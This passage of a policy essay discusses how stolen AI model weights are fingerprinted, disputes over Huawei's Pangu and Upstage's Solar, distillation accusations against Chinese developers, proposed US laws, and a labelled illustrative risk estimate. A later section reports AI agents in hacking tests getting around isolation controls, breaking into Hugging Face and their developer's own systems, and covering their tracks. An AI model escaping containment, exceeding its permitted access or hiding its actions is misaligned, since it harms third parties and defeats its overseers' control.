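In one experiment, researchers replaced the vocabulary of a small Qwen model and trained it on 12 billion word fragments. The estimated chance that the result matched the original model by coincidence was one in 10 to the power of 20,806. The exact figure matters little, because it depends on the assumption that unrelated models line up at random. To test that assumption, the researchers trained four small models from two random starting points on two sets of text. Only the models that shared a starting point matched.

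These methods do well in tests on known families of models. On the LeaFBench benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein's method classified every pair correctly and HonestAGI's was right 99.6% of the time. Crude attempts to disguise a model can ruin it without hiding its origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights, one model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from about 50% to 27%, close to guessing, but the fingerprint still matched almost perfectly.

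*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that also uses only the stored weights. An auditor with both models' weight files would not need to run either model or choose test questions.

Most AI companies keep their weights private, so outsiders can only send questions to their models. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test for that situation. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. A developer that shuffled its training data can therefore check whether a suspect model predicts the later examples better. An independently trained model's predictions should not follow that order. The Stanford researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that people had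 adapted from known originals. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance was at most about one in a hundred million.

The developer needs a record of the order in which it used its training data, and must show at least a sample of it to anyone it wants to convince. It also has to estimate the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage, which takes more work when a company's service returns only text. Comparing the models' answers is less reliable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data could behave more alike than an original and a model derived from it.

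### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

HonestAGI's method caused a public dispute in July 2025. Huawei had just released its Pangu Pro MoE model, which it said it had trained from scratch. On 4 July HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most other pairs in its comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had turned Qwen into a larger model and continued training it.

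Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation the next day. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but it provides little evidence about whether Huawei copied the weights. Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global.

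Other evidence was hard to assess. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee claimed Huawei had reused elements of Qwen. HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, where it had first appeared, although The Decoder found an archived copy still available.

In later research, HonestAGI's fingerprinting method did very well on LeaFBench. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that it often could not distinguish independently developed models from different-sized models in the same company's series. This suggests that the measure partly reflects how a company trains its models, not only whether it copied one. They rescaled the scores, so their results are not directly comparable with the 0.927 for Pangu. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model "of unclear origin".

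The correlation between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen was a good reason to ask Huawei for its training records, but it was not enough to show that Huawei had copied Qwen. Even if Huawei had, no government would have broken a pledge against cyber theft, because Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights for others to build on and both companies are Chinese.

Such records helped settle a Korean dispute six months later. On 1 January 2026 the head of another AI company accused the developer Upstage of building its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, citing a 96.8% similarity in one small group of weights. The next day Upstage disclosed the model's full training record at a public session streamed live on YouTube. Its chief executive explained that this group of weights looks similar in almost any modern language model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy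 Settled*. The accuser apologised on 3 January. Upstage had a strong incentive to disclose its record because it was competing for a place in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. A company suspected of using stolen weights has no such incentive in a country whose government denies the theft.

### What a fingerprint can miss

Outsiders cannot test a stolen model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that public AI products reveal nothing about private uses. They add that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them different answers.

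Further training can weaken some fingerprints. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that earlier methods can fail to identify a model's origin when its new owner continues training it on very different text. Some of those methods partly measured how similar the training texts were. The paper presents a fingerprint that survives such changes. Zhang and Goldstein's method also took time to recover in the experiment with the new vocabulary, and it found no significant match after the model had trained on 1.6 billion word fragments. They warn that a sophisticated thief might use disguises that their program does not yet recognise, so a failure to find a match does not clear a suspect.

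Distillation is a bigger gap. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that fingerprints based on weights are typically weak against it, since the new model need not contain any of the original's weights. Methods for detecting distillation use other evidence. Fingerprints also can't detect the theft of training methods, because a company that uses stolen methods to train its own model starts from its own random weights.

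Matches can also be false, sometimes deliberately. *SELF* (2025) shows that for two older methods, an accuser can choose test inputs that make unrelated models look related. A government looking for an excuse to impose sanctions could misuse such a result. Methods that examine only the weights avoid this problem, but their results also depend on which weights are compared, as the accusation against Upstage shows.

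The victim also has to reveal something about its own model. HonestAGI's fingerprint is only a few numbers per layer, so a developer could give it to an inspector without handing over the weights. Zhang and Goldstein's more exact test requires large tables from inside both models. Two rival governments would have to agree on an inspector they both trusted, or on a secure computer that released only the result.

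A convincing match shows that one model came from another, but not who stole the original or whether an official was involved. It is therefore much more useful for enforcing a recipient clause than for showing that a government broke a state-only pledge.

### How much evidence a response needs

Supporters of a pledge can reply that a government doesn't have to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt before it cancels a meeting, expels a diplomat or imposes sanctions. The United States sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero without a trial, and in 2015 the threat of sanctions alone appears to have influenced Beijing.

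The earlier figures support this reply. Suppose a response requires only that each point be more likely than not, and that this raises the chances of identifying the intruder to 0.8, showing government involvement to 0.7 and showing the purpose to 0.8. The developer still notices only half of all thefts, because a lower standard of proof doesn't help with a theft nobody has seen. Accusers could then make an adequate case for about 22% of breaches instead of 6%. A government that cheated ten times would have an 8% chance of escaping every accusation, down from 54%.

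A lower standard also means more mistakes. American export controls ended the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua's plans for mass production years before a judge acquitted it. If the United States wrongly punished China for a freelancer's theft, China could retaliate and would have less reason to keep the pledge. Allies might also refuse to join in because, as Baker and colleagues observe, other countries find it harder to verify the results of intelligence work.

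Governments can match their response to the evidence. A suspicious intrusion might justify a request for records, while a pattern of ignored requests might justify sanctions. Baker and colleagues point out that when a country refuses to cooperate with nuclear inspections, others can presume it has broken the rules, and a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. Neither is true of the 2015 pledge, which gave nobody a right to inspect anything. A pledge with deadlines for answering notices would be closer to the nuclear model.

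Even good evidence does not guarantee a response. CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets* reports that the Justice Department said it had pursued "every available avenue" against the Boyusec suspects before making the charges public, but the department did not accuse the Chinese government. If two governments agreed in advance which failures to comply would justify which responses, neither would have to decide during a trade negotiation whether to confront the other over a theft.

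## Which thefts of AI secrets a pledge would reach

Even if accusers could prove every breach, a pledge would protect an AI developer only against the thefts it covers, and developers also lose secrets in ways that involve neither a government nor a break-in.

### How secrets leave a developer

An intruder can break into a developer's network over the internet, the kind of theft Obama and Xi had in mind in their 2015 pledge. An insider can copy files from systems he uses for work, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or remember what he has read and take a job elsewhere. A thief may not need to touch the developer's own network at all, because developers rent servers, buy payroll and messaging software, and sometimes give a business partner a copy of a model to run. A rival can also use distillation without taking the weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the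 answers.

Weights are easier to guard than training methods because they are files, so a developer can keep few copies and give few people access. Methods are in source code, documents, messages and engineers' heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

Andrew Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team on AI and cybersecurity, expects this kind of know-how to become easier to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) observed that AI works best when a company gives it plenty of information, so companies are writing down experience that used to exist only in their employees' minds. Thieves who could once copy only a blueprint may soon be able to copy the skill needed to use it as well.

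The 2015 pledge covers hacking a developer or its supplier, but probably not getting secrets from an employee in conversation. A pledge on AI secrets would do better to follow the broader economic fact sheet from the same visit, because an agency barred from hacking a developer can still recruit one of its engineers.

### RAND's scale of attackers

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND sorted attackers into five levels according to the resources behind a single operation.

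| Level | Typical attacker | Rough upper limit on resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence service on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
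| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each attacker level has a matching security level. A developer at security level 3 should be able to stop a criminal syndicate but not a leading intelligence service. The researchers also listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each was for each category of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

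The scale measures attackers' ability, but whether a pledge covers a theft depends on whom the thief works for. If an intelligence service pays a level 3 contractor for a job that doesn't need its best people, a pledge would cover that theft, but not one by a criminal gang with the same skills. The scale also predates AI agents that can do much of a hacker's work, so its budgets probably overstate what some operations cost today.

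Outsiders know little about how well developers protect themselves. In its later study, RAND guessed, without inspecting them, that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced protections meant to stop most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state that singled it out. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind has recommended RAND's second to fourth security levels, depending on what a model can do. Specialists have drafted a first standard for the fifth level, which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. A pledge could therefore help most with protection against states.

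### Four known incidents

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that month that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but had said the intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for outside bug hunters, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

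The 2015 pledge would not apply to Cathedral, a private company that publicised a weakness and gave no competitor an advantage. A recipient clause would not apply either, because nobody used the data. If a foreign start-up had done the same, only a pledge with deadlines would have given Anthropic's government something to demand.

The same month, TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, but executives in such a room may well discuss plans and methods worth more than ageing weights. A pledge would matter here only if a government was behind the device. Even then, under the 2015 wording, the accuser would have to argue that a hidden recorder is "cyber-enabled".

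Model weights have also leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy for anyone to download. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders. Neither leak seems meant to help a particular company, and neither would have broken a pledge between governments.

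Judging by the public record, the 2015 pledge covers none of these four incidents. They provide little evidence of what states are doing in secret, but they show that a developer can lose control of its secrets even if every government keeps its word.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

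On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had evaded its access restrictions by sending questions through third parties, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

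Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three developers allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' questions with those of unrelated customers. A single question could look harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

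Lawfare noted that Google separately reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. The American companies hold the logs, so outsiders cannot check most of these claims. The number of queries is also weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to "extract capabilities from American AI models", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios promised to share information with American developers and work with them on defences. He imposed no penalties, and said only that the government would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told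 American diplomats to warn other governments, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, with knowledge taken from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot credited its own design. Khalid notes that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 only 15 days before K3's release, and quotes an American engineer, Braden Hancock, who thought that was too little time. Nathan Lambert, a researcher, argued that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier. The timing gives good reason to doubt that Fable 5 explains K3's abilities. It does not weaken Anthropic's earlier charge about older Claude models,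 because Moonshot had had much longer to query those.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encouraged the distillation but did not direct it.

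China rejected the charge the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the country's progress in AI was "the result of high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation between the two countries.

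### The proposed American laws

Lohn told the commission in April that it was uncertain whether existing American law forbids distillation. He said the main computer hacking statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the law on economic espionage might apply, but might not. A customer who asks a chatbot questions has not obviously broken into anything, and the chatbot's answers are what the developer sells. American trade secret law also lets a company study a rival's product to work out how it was made. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the thousands of false accounts would help a developer's case.

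An April bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would settle part of the question by covering the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction would count as an attack if the company responsible evaded access controls, used false credentials or broke terms of service that forbid such training. As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible. The department would then publish their names, and officials would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could choose to freeze the companies' property.

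The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost about $35 million up to 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

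Critics object that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because companies write their own and can change them at will. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a narrower alternative that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also describes a proposal to make the government publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists. Both changes would improve the bill, because without them Washington could blacklist a foreign company based largely on an American competitor's claims.

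Other proposals are milder. In October, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The Senate's draft defence budget would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and others derived from them. By mid-October, the government had still not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

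### Whether a pledge against theft covers distillation

The American agencies' September advisory almost certainly does not describe a breach of the 2015 pledge, even if every claim in it is true. Distillation happens over a network and clearly helps companies, so it meets the pledge's requirements about computers and commercial purpose. But an accuser would also have to show that distillation is theft, which American lawyers have not settled even under US law. And the agencies accused Beijing only of "awareness", which falls short of the support that the pledge prohibits.

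A new pledge could name distillation. Its drafters would have to separate fraud from ordinary research, perhaps by covering only companies that use false identities to extract a model's abilities on a large scale. A recipient clause would require each government to stop its own companies from doing this. That is more practical than policing hackers, because the accused are a few well-known companies that any government can find.

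The argument that taking answers from Claude is theft is weaker coming from American developers because, as Johnson notes, they face lawsuits from artists and media organisations who say the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. Beijing could ask why taking Claude's answers is theft if taking a newspaper's archive is not. The Americans would reply that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts. That is a real difference, but it concerns how the companies got the material, not whether they may train models on it.

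Including distillation in the pledge could also do more harm than good, since a clause about a charge that China denies might prevent an agreement that would otherwise protect weights. Developers can also do more about distillation than about a foreign intelligence service, because every question passes through a system they control. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had reduced the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. One defence stops all customers who use its newest models through its programming interface from editing the conversation around a record of the model's reasoning. The company admitted that such measures inconvenience some honest users and reduce its revenue. Negotiators would probably do better to leave distillation to these defences and a separate agreement.

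### Private intruders with AI tools

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate attacks on about 30 organisations. Lohn described how the attacker had linked about twenty AI models that did different jobs. The techniques were ordinary, but the method was dangerous because AI could keep trying different approaches against defences that each had some gaps. Lohn concluded in April 2026 that AI could substantially increase China's ability to break into systems, but that the risk was still "more hypothetical than realized".

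The evidence has grown stronger since then, and much of it concerns tools that anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days of one another in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

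The committees' Republican chairs want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so they had reason to choose alarming examples. But Cathedral's intrusion supports the same conclusion, and it involved a start-up and a leading American developer. A group at RAND's third level can now probably find and exploit software flaws in ways that used to require an intelligence service's staff.

Such a group still can't do everything a state can. A gang can't order a telecommunications company to hand over its traffic, and few gangs would spend years placing an agent inside a laboratory. AI also helps defenders. Lohn notes that most major past intrusions exploited basic lapses such as default passwords, and an AI system can search a company's networks for these and explain how to fix them.

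These tools would reduce the share of thefts that a pledge covers and make it easier for governments to deny involvement in the rest. When only a few states could carry out a particular intrusion, the skill required was evidence of who had done it. If a small company with rented AI agents could have done it too, investigators lose that clue and have to find a payment or a message that connects the intruder to officials.

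### Intrusions that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Hansen quotes OpenAI's account that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Khalid adds that the agents covered their tracks. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into outside organisations.

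Suppose a company tells its AI agents to improve a model, and they break into a foreign competitor's systems and copy its training notes. No official knew, so the government has not broken the 2015 pledge. No employee meant to steal anything, so a prosecutor might also struggle to prove a crime. Because the pledge requires intent, it is hard to apply even to a government's own AI agents. If a ministry's agents took the notes while carrying out an unrelated task, the ministry could truthfully say it had never intended to help a company.

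The company's later conduct is easier to judge. A recipient clause would require the company's government to act if the company discovered the notes and kept them. A pledge with deadlines would apply earlier, because the victim's government could send a notice without knowing whether a person or a program had planned the intrusion.

Negotiators could add a rule that whoever runs an AI agent is responsible for what it takes, whatever its instructions were. The operator would have to tell the owner promptly, delete the copies and not use them. Without such a rule, a company or an intelligence service could order a theft and then blame its software. The rule would be hard to enforce if the agents had already used what they took to train a model, since nobody can easily remove a method from a finished model. It would also depend on companies admitting embarrassing accidents to foreign competitors,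 which few will do unless their own government requires it.

In July, members of both American parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". They cited the Hugging Face incident, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. An agent that quietly copies a rival's notes would probably not count as capable of catastrophic harm.

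### An illustrative estimate

Some invented figures can illustrate roughly how much a pledge might achieve. Suppose that in a given year, a government unit has a 4 percent chance of stealing an important secret from a particular developer. The chance is 3 percent each for contractors under orders, speculative contractors and criminal groups, and 2 percent for companies stealing for their own use. These chances add up to 15 percentage points, which slightly overstates the chance of at least one theft (about 14 percent if the risks are independent). The figures exclude distillation.

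Suppose governments promise not to steal AI secrets, not to hire others to steal them and not to buy stolen ones, but keep the promise imperfectly. Theft by government units and by contractors under orders then falls by half, and theft by speculative contractors falls by a fifth because they lose some customers. The reductions for government units and contractors under orders total 3.5 points, but private intruders carry out 30 percent of those thefts instead, which adds back 1.05 points.

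| Source of risk | No pledge | Pledge on state conduct | Pledge with recipient clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government unit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Contractor under orders | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Speculative contractor | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Company stealing for its own use | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Criminal group | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Thefts displaced to private intruders | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| **Total** | **15** | **11.95** | **10.45** |

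The pledge reduces the risk by a fifth, from 15 points to about 12. With a recipient clause, contractors find fewer companies willing to buy, so their thefts fall by half instead of a fifth, and thefts by companies fall by 30 percent. This brings the total risk down to about 10.5 points, 30 percent below the original 15. The clause therefore increases the basic pledge's benefit by half, although it does not reduce thefts by criminals who want a ransom.

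Of the assumptions about the pledge, how far governments keep it matters most. If they ignored the promise not to steal or hire thieves, the total under the basic pledge would be 14.4 points, and if they kept it completely, the total would be 9.5. The second most important assumption is displacement. The total would be 10.9 points without any, but would return to 14.4 if private intruders replaced every theft that governments gave up. FireEye's figures suggest that displacement after 2015 was far from complete, but contractors now have much better tools.

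The starting risks matter even more. If AI tools doubled the risk from speculative contractors, companies and criminals, the total risk without a pledge would rise from 15 points to 23. The same basic pledge would reduce it only to about 19, which is still higher than the 15 points the developer faced without a pledge before the tools improved.

A developer could get as much protection as the basic pledge offers by improving its own security enough to stop a fifth of every kind of theft. Better security would also reduce the risk that remains under the pledge. In the example, private intruders acting without government orders account for about 70 percent of that remaining risk, up from 53 percent before the pledge.

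A developer therefore can't relax its defences against ordinary criminals and dishonest employees after two presidents reach an agreement. It needs to limit how many people and machines can reach the weights, check the suppliers that hold its data, and watch for staff who copy documents they don't need. It also has to keep its own agents from accessing other companies' systems without permission. Spending on protection from states still makes sense, because in the example states and their contractors account for 3.5 points even after the pledge.

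Lohn wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public money or relief from regulation. He also suggests mandatory security rules for developers large enough to afford them. Such rules would work against every kind of intruder, and the United States could adopt them without waiting for China.
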